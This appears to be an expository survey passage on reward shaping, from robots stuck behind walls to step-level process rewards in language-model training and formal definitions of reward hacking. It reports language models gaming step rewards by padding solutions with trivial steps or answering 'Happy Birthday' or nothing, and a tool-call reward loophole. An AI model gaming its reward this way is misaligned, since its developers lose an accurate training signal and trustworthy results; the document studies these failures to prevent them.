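Suppose a robot moves on a grid, one square at a time. A U-shaped wall, one square thick, forms a dead-end corridor three squares long, and the robot stands at the closed end. The goal is two squares away, directly behind the wall. To reach it, the robot must take three steps back out of the corridor, two sideways to clear the arm of the U, five forward along the outside, and two sideways to the goal.

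| Steps taken | Where the robot is | Steps still to go | Straight-line distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closed end of the corridor | 12 | 2.0 |
| 3 | Just outside the corridor | 9 | 5.0 |
| 5 | Clear of the arm | 7 | 5.4 |
| 8 | Most of the way along the outside | 4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | Past the wall | 2 | 2.0 |
| 12 | Goal | 0 | 0 |

At the end of each run, the robot receives 1 if it is at the goal and otherwise receives the negative of its straight-line distance from the goal. Staying at the wall earns −2 and taking the detour earns 1, so the policy with the highest reward is the one that reaches the goal. But a run that stops anywhere in the first nine steps of the detour earns less than −2. A learner that improves its policy by small changes will therefore settle at the wall. This is a *local optimum*, a behaviour that no small change improves, though a very different behaviour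 would do better.

If the designer measures path length around the wall instead, the robot's reward is −12 at the closed end and rises by one with each step of the detour. This removes the local optimum without changing the best policy.

Potential-based shaping guarantees only that the detour stays optimal. If the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal and γ = 0.9, a learner at distance 2 gets a shaping reward of −0.7 for the first step back, to distance 3, and 0.2 for staying put.

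This failure differs from hovering in what would happen to a learner that started with the right policy. The robot behind the wall would keep taking the detour, because nothing else earns as much, while the robot in the pit would learn to stop leaving. More exploration might help the robot behind the wall, but it would only help the robot in the pit discover hovering sooner. A more accurate distance wouldn't help the robot in the pit either, because height already measures exactly how many steps remain, and hovering still earns the most reward.

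### Ignoring the goal

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, warned that pursuing an objective can prevent a program from reaching it. They studied robots in mazes with dead ends. A neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm bred new networks from the ones that scored best. One version of the algorithm scored a network by how close its robot came to the goal. The other, called novelty search, ignored the goal and favoured networks whose robots ended up somewhere new.

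In *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), novelty search significantly outperformed the goal-based search, both in the maze and at making a two-legged robot walk. Lehman and Stanley concluded that a search can sometimes do best without using its goal, a result they found strange.

A robot at the bottom of a dead end near the goal gets a good score for distance, so a search that rewards closeness to the goal keeps breeding from it. Novelty search stops rewarding that dead end once a few robots have visited it. The result shows that a misleading distance can be worse than no information about the goal. It doesn't show how often distances mislead, since these mazes had dead ends that brought robots close to the goal. A maze also has a limited number of places to end up, so a search for new ones has a fair chance of reaching the goal. In a task with many more possible outcomes, most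 new ones could be useless.

### Learning from the goal the robot did reach

A robot can also learn from a failed attempt by treating the place it reached as its goal. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, compare this to a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been farther right, so the player has learned how to hit that spot.

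The program stores each run twice, once with the original goal and once with the object's final position as the goal. Each step earns a reward of 0 if the object is at its target and −1 otherwise. A failed run therefore earns −1 at every step under the original goal but counts as a success under the new one. The policy receives the goal as an input, so what it learns about one target can help it with others.

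The experiments used a simulated robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box to a target, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and picking up a box and holding it in the air. With relabelled goals, the arm learned all three almost perfectly, averaged over five training runs. For the third task, half the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper. Without relabelling, the arm failed at all three tasks with the same success-only reward.

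Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the success-only reward with ones based on distance, either penalising the remaining distance or rewarding reductions in it, with both plain and squared distances. They also tried rescaling the distances, capping large ones and adding a term to draw the gripper towards the object. The arm didn't learn any of the tasks with any of these rewards, with or without goal relabelling. The success-only reward therefore did better than the distance rewards only when combined with relabelling.

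The first of their two explanations is the large mismatch between the reward and the test for success. A run succeeded if it ended with the box within 7 centimetres of its target, or the puck within 20, whereas the distance rewards depended on the object's exact position throughout the run.

Distance rewards also penalise clumsy attempts, which discourages exploration. Suppose a box is 10 centimetres from its target and an untrained arm pushes it 5 centimetres, as often away from the target as towards it. If the penalty is the squared distance, it is 100 when the arm leaves the box alone and either 25 or 225 after a push, which averages 125. The arm does better by not touching the box until more than five pushes in eight go the right way. Under the success-only reward, a bad push is penalised no more than leaving the box alone. In some of their experiments, Andrychowicz and colleagues saw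 arms that had learned not to touch the box.

In the second explanation, the arm is stuck in a local optimum even though there is no wall, since an arm that could push accurately would earn more than one that left the box alone. The first explanation could instead mean that the reward's optimum is itself wrong. The experiments didn't separate the two, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

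Lanka and Wu (2018), in *ARCHER*, also found that relabelling did poorly with a distance reward, on two other simulated tasks. When they made the rewards for relabelled runs more generous than those for real runs, the learners needed less practice but still finished below learners rewarded only for success. In one task, an arm only had to reach a target, with no object to avoid, so a reluctance to touch things can't be the whole explanation.

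These older results don't show that distance rewards fail in general. Benchmark developers still write dense rewards that include distances. In 2025, Tan and colleagues trained robot arms using a vision-language model's estimates of progress. In a third current approach, the robot plans towards an image of the goal, using no reward but still relying on a distance.

### Pushing two attempts apart

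Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, kept the distance reward and added a way out of its local optima. Their method, Sibling Rivalry, makes two attempts from the same start towards the same goal. An attempt that reaches the goal earns 1. Otherwise it earns

−(distance to the goal) + (distance to where the other attempt ended)

with a maximum of 0.

Suppose one attempt ends at the closed end of the U-shaped corridor. The second attempt earns −2 if it ends there too, or if it ends one, two or three steps back along the corridor, because it gains as much by moving away from the first attempt as it loses by moving away from the goal. The reward then rises to −1.8 once the robot has cleared the arm of the U, −0.8 after eight steps and 0 after nine, and it jumps to 1 at the goal. Taking the detour therefore no longer lowers the robot's reward.

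The formula gives the attempt that stayed at the wall a reward of −2 + 3, capped at 0, if the other attempt ended three squares away, just outside the corridor. Training on that reward would teach the learner to return to the wall. The method therefore leaves the attempt that ended closer to the goal out of training unless it reached the goal or the two attempts ended within a chosen distance of each other.

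When one attempt reaches the goal, the two distances in the formula become nearly equal. The other attempt then gets 1 for reaching the goal and about 0 for anything else, so the repulsion fades as the robot learns the task.

Trott and colleagues tested the method in two mazes. In one, the learner steered a point through corridors. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk around a U-shaped wall. The table shows how many of five training runs found the goal.

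| Training signal | Point maze | U-shaped maze |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 0 | 0 |
| Distance with Sibling Rivalry | 5 | 5 |
| Success only, with relabelled goals | 1 | 3 |
| Success only, with a curiosity bonus | 1 | 2 |

Relabelling did much worse here than on the robot-arm tasks. An attempt that ends in the corridor teaches the robot how to reach other places in the corridor, which may not help it much to reach a goal on the far side of the wall. Even the three runs that found the goal in the U-shaped maze never became reliable.

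In two further tasks, the distance reward created a local optimum even though neither task required a detour. In the first, the learner moved around a 13 by 13 grid, switching squares on and off to copy a picture, and the distance was the number of wrong squares. An untrained learner that switches a square on usually makes the picture worse, so the learner soon stopped switching squares. In the second, a learner had to build a structure in the game Minecraft. With the distance reward alone, it stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 runs. Both failures resemble that of the arm that wouldn't touch the box, and Sibling Rivalry overcame both. Relabelling also worked quickly on the picture task, where failed attempts do teach the learner how its actions change the picture.

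With longer U-shaped walls, the method worked only if the experimenters carefully chose the threshold for including the closer attempt. Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, warn that pushing a learner away from one local optimum can create others. Trott and colleagues make the same point about pushing a learner away from a fixed place, so in their method the place to avoid changes with each pair of attempts.

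### Planners that get stuck

A robot can get stuck behind a wall even if it isn't learning from rewards. Many robots plan as they go. The controller uses a model to predict the results of many short sequences of actions, starts on the sequence that scores best and then plans again. If the controller scores sequences by distance to the goal and the detour takes more steps than a sequence contains, every plan that leaves the dead end scores worse than staying.

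Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TAMPC*, define a trap as a set of states that excludes the goal and that a controller never leaves once it enters. Their robots had no cameras and no training with obstacles, so they could detect walls only by touch. When contact made the robot's movements differ from the controller's predictions, the controller checked whether the robot's recent average speed was below 60 per cent of its speed in open space. If so, it treated the robot as trapped.

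The controller then stopped pursuing the goal for up to 20 steps. It tried mixtures of two recovery plans: returning to where things last behaved normally, and going where it had recently moved most freely. It favoured whichever mixture produced the most movement. Zhong and colleagues write that in a trap "we assume any movement is good, even away from the goal". As a permanent reward, this would encourage the robot to wander forever, but it applied only until the robot got free or the time ran out. Afterwards, the controller penalised repeating similar actions near the trap, and let this penalty fade so that it wouldn't permanently block a route to the goal.

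The table shows successes in ten trials of each task. The two older methods were also designed to escape traps.

| Task | TAMPC | First older method | Second older method | Planner with no trap handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block past walls (two simulated tasks) | 8 and 9 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Peg into a hole inside a U-shaped wall, simulated | 7 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| The same, real robot | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
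| Peg into a hole behind a straight wall, simulated | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Ten trials are too few to rank methods with close results, but the differences on block pushing are large. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the recovery plans with random actions, successes fell from 8 to 1 on one pushing task and from 9 to 4 on the other, probably because freeing a block takes a long series of pushes that turn it against the wall.

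Recent planners often measure distance in a space that a neural network has learned. The network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and the planner looks for actions that it predicts will bring the list close to the one for an image of the goal. Two images can have similar lists even when a wall separates the places they show, and this can trap the planner. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering* that if a planner keeps no record of where it has been, its chance of escaping at each step doesn't grow with the time it has spent in the trap. A larger search may raise that chance, but it still uses the same misleading distance.

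Their remedy stores the lists for places the robot has visited during the current attempt, and adds a penalty to plans that end near them. In FourRoom, a navigation task with rooms and doors, the penalty could reach twice the average cost of a plan. As the robot records more of the trap, the penalty for staying there grows until a plan that leaves has the lowest total cost. The method needs no training, and over 150 attempts at FourRoom it raised one planner's success rate from 41.3 to 62.7 per cent.

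To test whether the memory caused the escapes, Zhao and colleagues picked 40 moments in FourRoom when the ordinary planner had been stuck for 30 steps. They restarted the robot from each one twice under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Escaped within 90 steps | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner | 0.525 | 0.20 |
| Planner with a random extra cost | 0.500 | 0.05 |
| Planner with remembered places | 0.700 | 0.38 |

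This is good evidence that the memory helped, because the three conditions started from identical positions and the random cost was about as large as the memory's. The memory showed no clear benefit in two tasks that involved moving objects, where the escape rate went from 0.70 to 0.74 and from 0.23 to 0.19. Those changes could easily be chance. The repulsion can also be too strong. At 32 times its standard strength, success in FourRoom fell to 20.7 per cent, half the ordinary planner's rate.

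### What counts as an escape

A distance that has created a trap can't show whether the robot has got out of it. In the U-shaped corridor, the robot's straight-line distance to the goal increases for the first five steps of a successful detour. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the planner's distance rose while the robot was leaving the trap and fell only once the goal was within reach.

They therefore judged escapes by the task's own measure of distance to the goal, which the planner didn't use. The robot had to complete the task or get closer to the goal than it had been when the trap began, by more than 5 per cent of its starting distance. Zhong and colleagues' controller used a looser test during the attempt, which the robot passed if it had moved far enough from where it was stuck or its movements had become predictable again. This test helps decide when to resume the task, but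 a robot can pass it by moving to another dead end. To judge the final results, Zhong and colleagues measured the remaining distance around the walls, using a map that the robot didn't have.

A learner can also escape a trap without reaching the goal. In FourRoom, 70 per cent of the restarted attempts with memory escaped within 90 steps, but only 38 per cent reached the goal.

### Measuring the wrong point

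A distance can also mislead when the program measures it at the wrong place. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm completed a stack too rarely to learn from success alone, so they added smaller rewards for earlier stages. The arm received 0.125 per step when its fingers were near the brick, 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 when the stack was complete.

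They expected the brick to be that high only if the arm was holding it. But at one stage of the design, the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. If the point was on the underside, for example, turning the brick upside down would raise that point by the height of the brick, even if the brick never left the table.

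With the final values, a completed stack gives four times as much reward per step as a grasp, so stacking would probably still be the best policy. Flipping would be a local optimum, since the arm would lose an easy reward while it learned to grip.

Popov and colleagues mention another local optimum in the same task. Some arms picked up the brick but wouldn't stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. If the gap lasts ten steps, the arm loses 2.5 points. A completed stack then earns 0.75 more per step than holding the brick, so the arm recovers the loss in four steps. An arm that usually drops the brick loses the 2.5 points without recovering them. The paper describes these failures in a single sentence and doesn't say how common they were.

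Popov and colleagues solved the task in two ways. The first added rewards that grew smoothly as the fingers approached the brick and as the held brick approached the stack. The second needed no distance reward and instead started each run at a random point along a successful run by a controller they had already trained. Runs that began near the end gave the arm early successes to learn from, so a reward for success alone was enough.

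### What each remedy needs to know

Measuring distance by path length removes the local optimum directly, but the designer needs a map or another way to find a route around obstacles. Path length is also hard to define for tasks such as turning a block against a wall.

Hlynsson and Wiskott suggest estimating from experience how many actions it takes to reach the goal. They train a network on recorded runs to predict the coming reward, discounted by how many steps away it is. With γ = 0.99, a success 12 steps away counts as 0.89 and one 50 steps away as 0.61. They then use the network's prediction as a potential. If the recordings include runs around a wall, the predictions reflect the detour without needing a map. In their experiments, this shaping helped in the environment with the largest number of possible states.

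The recordings can come from a robot that moves at random, but it has to reach the goal in some of them. In the U-shaped corridor, a robot choosing at random among four directions would complete the detour in exactly 12 steps about once in 8 million attempts. Longer runs would succeed more often, but in a large maze the robot might still never reach the goal. Travel times from random runs are also longer than the shortest route would take, though they may still rank places correctly by how close they are to the goal.

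| Remedy | What it needs | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | A map or a route planner | Unknown obstacles, or tasks that aren't about travel |
| Learned travel time | Recorded runs that reach the goal | Places and routes missing from the recordings |
| Novelty | A description of behaviour that picks out useful differences | Tasks where most new behaviour is useless |
| Success-only reward with relabelled goals | A way to tell which goal a failed run reached | Goals very different from anything reached so far |
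| Repulsion from a sibling attempt | Two complete attempts from the same start, and a well-chosen threshold | Long detours |
| Repulsion from remembered places | A predictive model and time to replan often | Short attempts, or a goal close to places already visited |
| Starting near the goal | A demonstrator or trained controller that can get there | Tasks that nobody can yet do |

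## Step-by-step rewards in training language models

A language model solves a maths problem by writing out a series of steps and then a final answer. A reward for a correct answer, called an *outcome reward*, is a sparse task reward, like the robot's reward for leaving the pit. To give the model earlier feedback, developers can train a second network, a *process reward model*, to score each step. The score plays the same role as distance in the robot's reward, because it estimates how close a partial solution is to a correct answer.

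In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a language model continue each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A process reward model learned to predict these labels and gave each step a score between 0 and 1.

In their first experiments, the model being trained received the sum of its step scores, plus 5 for a correct final answer. That sum is a position reward, so it grows with the number of steps. Suppose a correct solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. It earns 3.3 for the steps and 5 for the answer, or 8.3 in total. If the model adds six trivial steps that score 0.9 each and then gets the answer wrong, it earns 8.7.

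### Repeating trivial steps

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on maths problems. Before training, it correctly answered 24.9 per cent of the problems in the MATH test set. Training on the outcome reward alone raised this to 30.6 per cent. When they added the step scores, accuracy fell to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training problems, and the solutions became much longer.

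One problem asked for the tenth term of a number sequence. The trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which did none of the work but scored 0.98 and 0.96. Later steps were just a single word or an emoji. The process reward model gave some of these only 0.12 or 0.13, which partly reflected their uselessness, but any positive score still added to the total. The solution earned 146.42. Because no step can score more than 1, it must have had at least 147 steps.

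This is the same failure as the boat circling for targets, except that the model doesn't need to find a loop in its environment because it can always write another step.

Two common ways to discourage long answers, averaging the step scores and subtracting a constant for each step, don't reliably stop padding from raising the reward. When Gao and colleagues added repeated text to correct solutions, the padded version could still earn more than the original under either method.

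### Capping scores and rewarding differences

Their first repair, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with 0. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.7 gets −0.1. The model therefore can't raise its total reward by adding more good steps.

The second repair, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets only the reward for the final answer. In the four-step solution, the step rewards are

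0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, 0.8 and 0

These add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. The scores in between cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, so extra steps in the middle can't raise the total.

Potential-based shaping subtracts in the opposite order, however, and this matters because the training algorithm credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards. With potential-based shaping and no discounting, the shaping rewards from any point onwards add up to minus the potential already reached, whatever the model writes next. With Delta, they add up to that step's score. Delta therefore still gives more credit to a step that scores well than to one that scores badly, and the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't apply.

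Suppose the model can write either a trivial step that scores 0.98 or a useful but risky one that scores 0.7. With Gao and colleagues' weights, the useful step earns more reward on average only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5.6 percentage points. Delta removes the reward for writing endless steps, but it can still favour safe steps over useful ones.

Both repairs stopped the collapse. Used together, they brought accuracy to 31.4 per cent, compared with 30.6 for the outcome reward alone. Across six models of different sizes and training, the combination scored 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points higher than the outcome reward on MATH in five cases and 0.4 points lower in one. These figures are for answers in which the model always chose its most likely next word. Once the repairs were in place, the step scores added little.

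### Valuing a solution by its weakest step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) built on the fact that process reward models are good at choosing between finished answers. They used theirs to pick the best of 1,024 answers to each MATH problem, judging each answer mainly by its lowest-scoring step. This raised accuracy from 42.4 per cent for a single answer to 62.6 per cent. They argued that training should also use the lowest score, instead of the sum of the scores, because one bad step can ruin a solution.

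Under this rule, every step up to and including the weakest one gets the weakest step's score as its return, and later steps get 0. In practice, training uses a smoother version that gives low scores much more weight than high ones.

The table shows the value each rule assigns to three solutions, before any reward for the final answer. The flawed solution has a mistake in its third step.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Clip (threshold 0.8) | Delta | Weakest step |
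|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 3.3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Padded | The same, with six more steps at 0.9 before the last | 8.7 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Flawed | 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.3 | 2.1 | −1.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

An example from Cheng and colleagues' training shows another problem with summing step scores. A model wrote three planning steps and six calculation steps, and got the answer wrong. Their process reward model gave the incorrect steps negative scores, but it scored the planning steps so highly that the whole solution totalled 2.54. The sum of the scores from each step onwards was positive for all three planning steps and negative for all six calculation steps, including correct ones. Training on the sum would therefore teach the model to plan and never calculate. Under the smoothed weakest-step rule, all nine steps had negative returns, and the first incorrect step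 had the lowest.

They tested both rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5 per cent on five sets of competition problems before training. With the sum rule, training collapsed at step 25, and the average was about 30 per cent by step 80. Training with the weakest-step rule was stable for more than 200 steps. The table shows the best results.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 48.3% |
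| Weakest step only | 49.3% |
| Weakest step, plus an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The combined reward also did best on two other models. But on this model, nearly all of its five-point lead over the outcome reward came from one benchmark, AMC23, so the average overstates how broad the improvement was. The evidence that step scores speed up training is stronger. Training with them reached the same accuracy on a set of MATH problems in about 30 per cent of the training steps needed without them.

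The weakest-step rule also led to gaming when it was the only reward. By step 270, the model was answering some problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model processes text from left to right, so it scored these as harmless openings, with no indication that the solution was missing. The rule created an incentive to stop there, because another step can lower the minimum score but never raise it. The robot that took the drop at the bottom of the pit had a similar incentive to end its run early. Cheng and colleagues saw this gaming in every experiment that used step scores alone, and recommend adding some outcome rewards to prevent it.

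*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, lists meaningless repetition and solutions with too few steps among the common forms of reward gaming. Fixing one can easily encourage the other.

### Why DeepSeek used outcome rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek chose not to score individual steps when it trained its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that learned reward models are prone to being gamed in large-scale training, whether they judge steps or final answers. Retraining them in response takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reviews the original report, adds as reasons that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

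For maths and code, DeepSeek instead used fixed rules to check the answer and its format. Training on these rewards raised the accuracy of an early version, R1-Zero, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024, a maths competition. Outcome rewards can therefore be enough when the model already succeeds fairly often. The result is weaker evidence against step scores, which might help more on problems that a model almost never solves.

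DeepSeek used learned reward models for general requests, where no rule can check the answer. In the last stage of training R1, it used rewards based on people's preferences only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer use the model could learn to game the rewards.

Other developers have struggled to design step rewards. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes attempts to divide solutions into steps by sentence, line or explicit marker, and to score the steps with a language model, fixed rules or measures of uncertainty. None of these attempts helped on the two datasets and three model sizes tested. Rewards that looked plausible for linear algebra didn't carry over to logic.

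### Rewarding a tool call

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes process reward models as increasingly used, but some recent methods measure progress without them. In *TACO* (2026), Feng, Wu and colleagues train a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge part of a picture. A crop may reveal a small detail, waste time or mislead the model.

During training, the program prompts the model for an answer before the code runs, and again after the model has seen the result and reasoned about it. Each answer scores 1 if it is correct, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is missing. The reward for the tool call is the second score minus the first. A call that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns 2, and a call that doesn't change the score earns 0.

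This is a potential difference with γ = 1, where Φ is the score of the answer the model would give now. Robo-Dopamine used a similar difference for robot arms, with a learned estimate of progress instead of an answer checker.

Feng and colleagues also tried adding the two scores instead of subtracting. A model can then score 2 by writing the correct answer before it calls the tool, whether or not the call helps. This version's accuracy rose fastest at first but ended below that of a model trained only on final answers. Across five benchmarks, it averaged 67.5 per cent, while the version that used the difference averaged 72.0.

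Rewarding the difference also has a loophole. A model that can already answer correctly earns nothing from this reward if it does so before the tool call, but earns 2 if it gives a wrong answer first and the right one afterwards. Full potential-based shaping would close it by also rewarding the change before the first test and subtracting the remaining potential at the end. There is no sign that the model exploited this loophole. Its responses became shorter during training, and it answered faster than comparable models, which Feng and colleagues attribute to fewer tool calls.

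### Comparing answers within a group

Feng and colleagues present potential-based shaping as an argument for their design and not as a guarantee. One reason is that their training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), doesn't use rewards directly. It makes several attempts at each question and converts each attempt's reward into an *advantage*, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt:

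advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group vary. Suppose all four attempts at a question fail, and small shaping rewards give them 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Without shaping, if one attempt in four succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the successful attempt's advantage is 1.73. Training therefore reinforces a failed attempt with a bonus of 0.03 almost as strongly as a success. Making the shaping rewards ten times smaller wouldn't help, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

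Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found that step-by-step rewards can ruin training. Wang trained language models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, with a reward of 10 for success. The models also predicted what they would observe next, and at each step they earned a tenth of the change in their prediction accuracy. These extra rewards could total at most 0.1 per attempt.

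Even so, all eleven runs that kept this reward and the usual normalisation collapsed, including some on a second benchmark. On ALFWorld, the models ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks, because familiar situations are easy to predict. Cutting the weight of the reward to a tenth made no difference. The program normalised individual steps, so the cancellation over a whole attempt didn't prevent the collapse. The prediction score also depended on the model's own predictions, so it wasn't an ordinary potential.

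Wang then changed one part of the method at a time, using a mid-sized model. The table shows the average success rate near the end of training.

| Prediction reward | Normalisation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Usual | 49.5% |
| Yes | Usual | 1.0% |
| Yes | Usual, ignoring groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Yes | Subtract the average only | 51.6% |
| No | Subtract the average only | 52.6% |

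Most of these figures come from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the collapse is far too large to be chance. Removing the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse, and the prediction reward then neither helped nor hurt. Withdrawing the reward early enough also prevented the collapse, but withdrawing it later did not, and no collapsed model recovered.

The problem extends beyond small bonuses. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight each question gets, so training generally no longer follows the direction that would most increase the expected reward. The theorem of Ng and colleagues covers policies that maximise expected return, so it can't guarantee the result of training with a slightly different objective.

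*TACO* is less exposed to the amplification that Wang found, because it normalises the tool reward separately before multiplying it by 0.15, so the normalisation can't cancel that weight. But it can't regain the guarantee simply by switching to full potential-based shaping. All attempts at a question would then have the same shaping total, which cancels out when the method compares them.

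## Predicting and testing what a shaped reward will teach

In nearly all of these cases, the designers found that a reward was faulty by training a learner on it and watching what happened. Designers can use theory to identify some faulty rewards before training, though theory is better at showing that a reward could mislead a learner than that it will.

### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A learner can hack a proxy reward if some change of policy raises the expected return under the proxy and lowers it under the task reward. The definition ignores how likely the learner is to make that change, because nobody can reliably predict the path training will take.

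One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy reward can safely leave out the kitchen, but rewarding only the attic is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms, which are worth more to the owner together. In this example, leaving rooms out is safe only if their total value to the owner is no more than that of any single room the proxy still rewards.

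This robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Safe proxies become much rarer when a policy can also choose at random. Suppose the pit robot has three policies. The designer puts some value on reaching the rim, because a person could lift the robot out from there, but the proxy rewards only leaving the pit.

| Policy | Task return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the pit | 10 | 1 |
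| Stop at the rim | 4 | 0 |
| Stay at the bottom | 0 | 0 |
| Leave in 30% of runs, otherwise stay at the bottom | 3 | 0.3 |

With only the first three policies, the proxy is safe because it never reverses the task reward's order, although it doesn't distinguish the rim from the bottom. Adding the random policy in the last row makes the proxy unsafe. If the robot switches from stopping at the rim to the random policy, its proxy return rises from 0 to 0.3 but its task return falls from 4 to 3.

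Under the task reward, stopping at the rim is worth as much as leaving in 40 per cent of runs, but under the proxy it is worth only as much as leaving in none. A policy that leaves in 20 per cent of runs therefore scores higher than stopping at the rim under the proxy and lower under the task reward. The same argument applies to other policies, so the proxy is safe only if the two percentages match for every policy, in which case both rewards rank all policies identically.

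Skalse and colleagues proved that this also holds for policies that choose at random at each step, even if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. Apart from rewards that give every policy the same return, a proxy is therefore safe over all policies only if it ranks them exactly as the task reward does. Potential-based shaping preserves this ranking, but few other rewards a designer might write would.

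The definition is strict, as the paper acknowledges, because it counts a proxy as unsafe even if the only policies it misjudges are ones that no learner would find. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, which the paper cites, training on a deliberately imperfect proxy led to gaming in only five of nine settings, so an unsafe proxy often does no harm.

### A correlation that training can break

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that designers imagine ordinary behaviour and pick a proxy that goes along with success in it. They require a proxy to correlate with the task reward over the states and actions that a *reference policy* visits. Gaming occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less task reward than the reference policy.

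In one traffic simulation, a few automated cars share a motorway with human drivers. The task is to shorten journeys, and the proxy reward is average speed. Among human drivers, faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. The automated cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let motorway traffic flow freely but left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation in human traffic gave no evidence about that case.

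If r is the correlation, and the gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

task gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)]/r

where D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's states and actions depart from the reference policy's. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1.5. If D is 4, the task reward rises by at least 0.375. If D is 9, the bound is −0.375, which guarantees no improvement. This suggests a remedy, which is to train on the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy.

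The table shows task rewards, where higher is better.

| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Policies trained on the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy in all five settings, and the penalty prevented this. But these results use the best penalty strength for each setting, and finding it required the task reward, which a designer with only a proxy doesn't have. For the chatbot, the "task reward" was itself a larger reward model.

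Penalising changes in the policy's choices, as language-model training commonly does, brought little or no improvement in the pandemic and insulin settings. A policy can give slightly less insulin at each step and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, so the penalty has to cover the states that the policy reaches.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of all the task rewards that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. The next table compares this method with the penalty method. A score of 0 means the policy performs as well as the reference policy.

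| Setting | Task reward, penalty | Task reward, worst-case training | Worst case, penalty | Worst case, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5.31 million | −63 |
| Chatbot | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

Worst-case training did better than the penalty method on the measure it optimises, sometimes by a factor of thousands, but did worse on the actual task reward in three of these four settings. In the fourth, the penalty method finished below the reference policy, which is gaming by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. In a fifth setting, insulin dosing, the two were close on task reward. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty method, because Liu and colleagues chose their own method's settings without consulting the task reward.

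The correlation-based definition is easier to satisfy than the strict one, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to prove that its corrected proxies can't be gamed. But the definition has a gap when rewards are sparse. If the reference robot never leaves the pit, its task reward is always 0 and has no correlation with anything. A trained robot that hovers at the rim does no worse than the reference, so this doesn't count as gaming.

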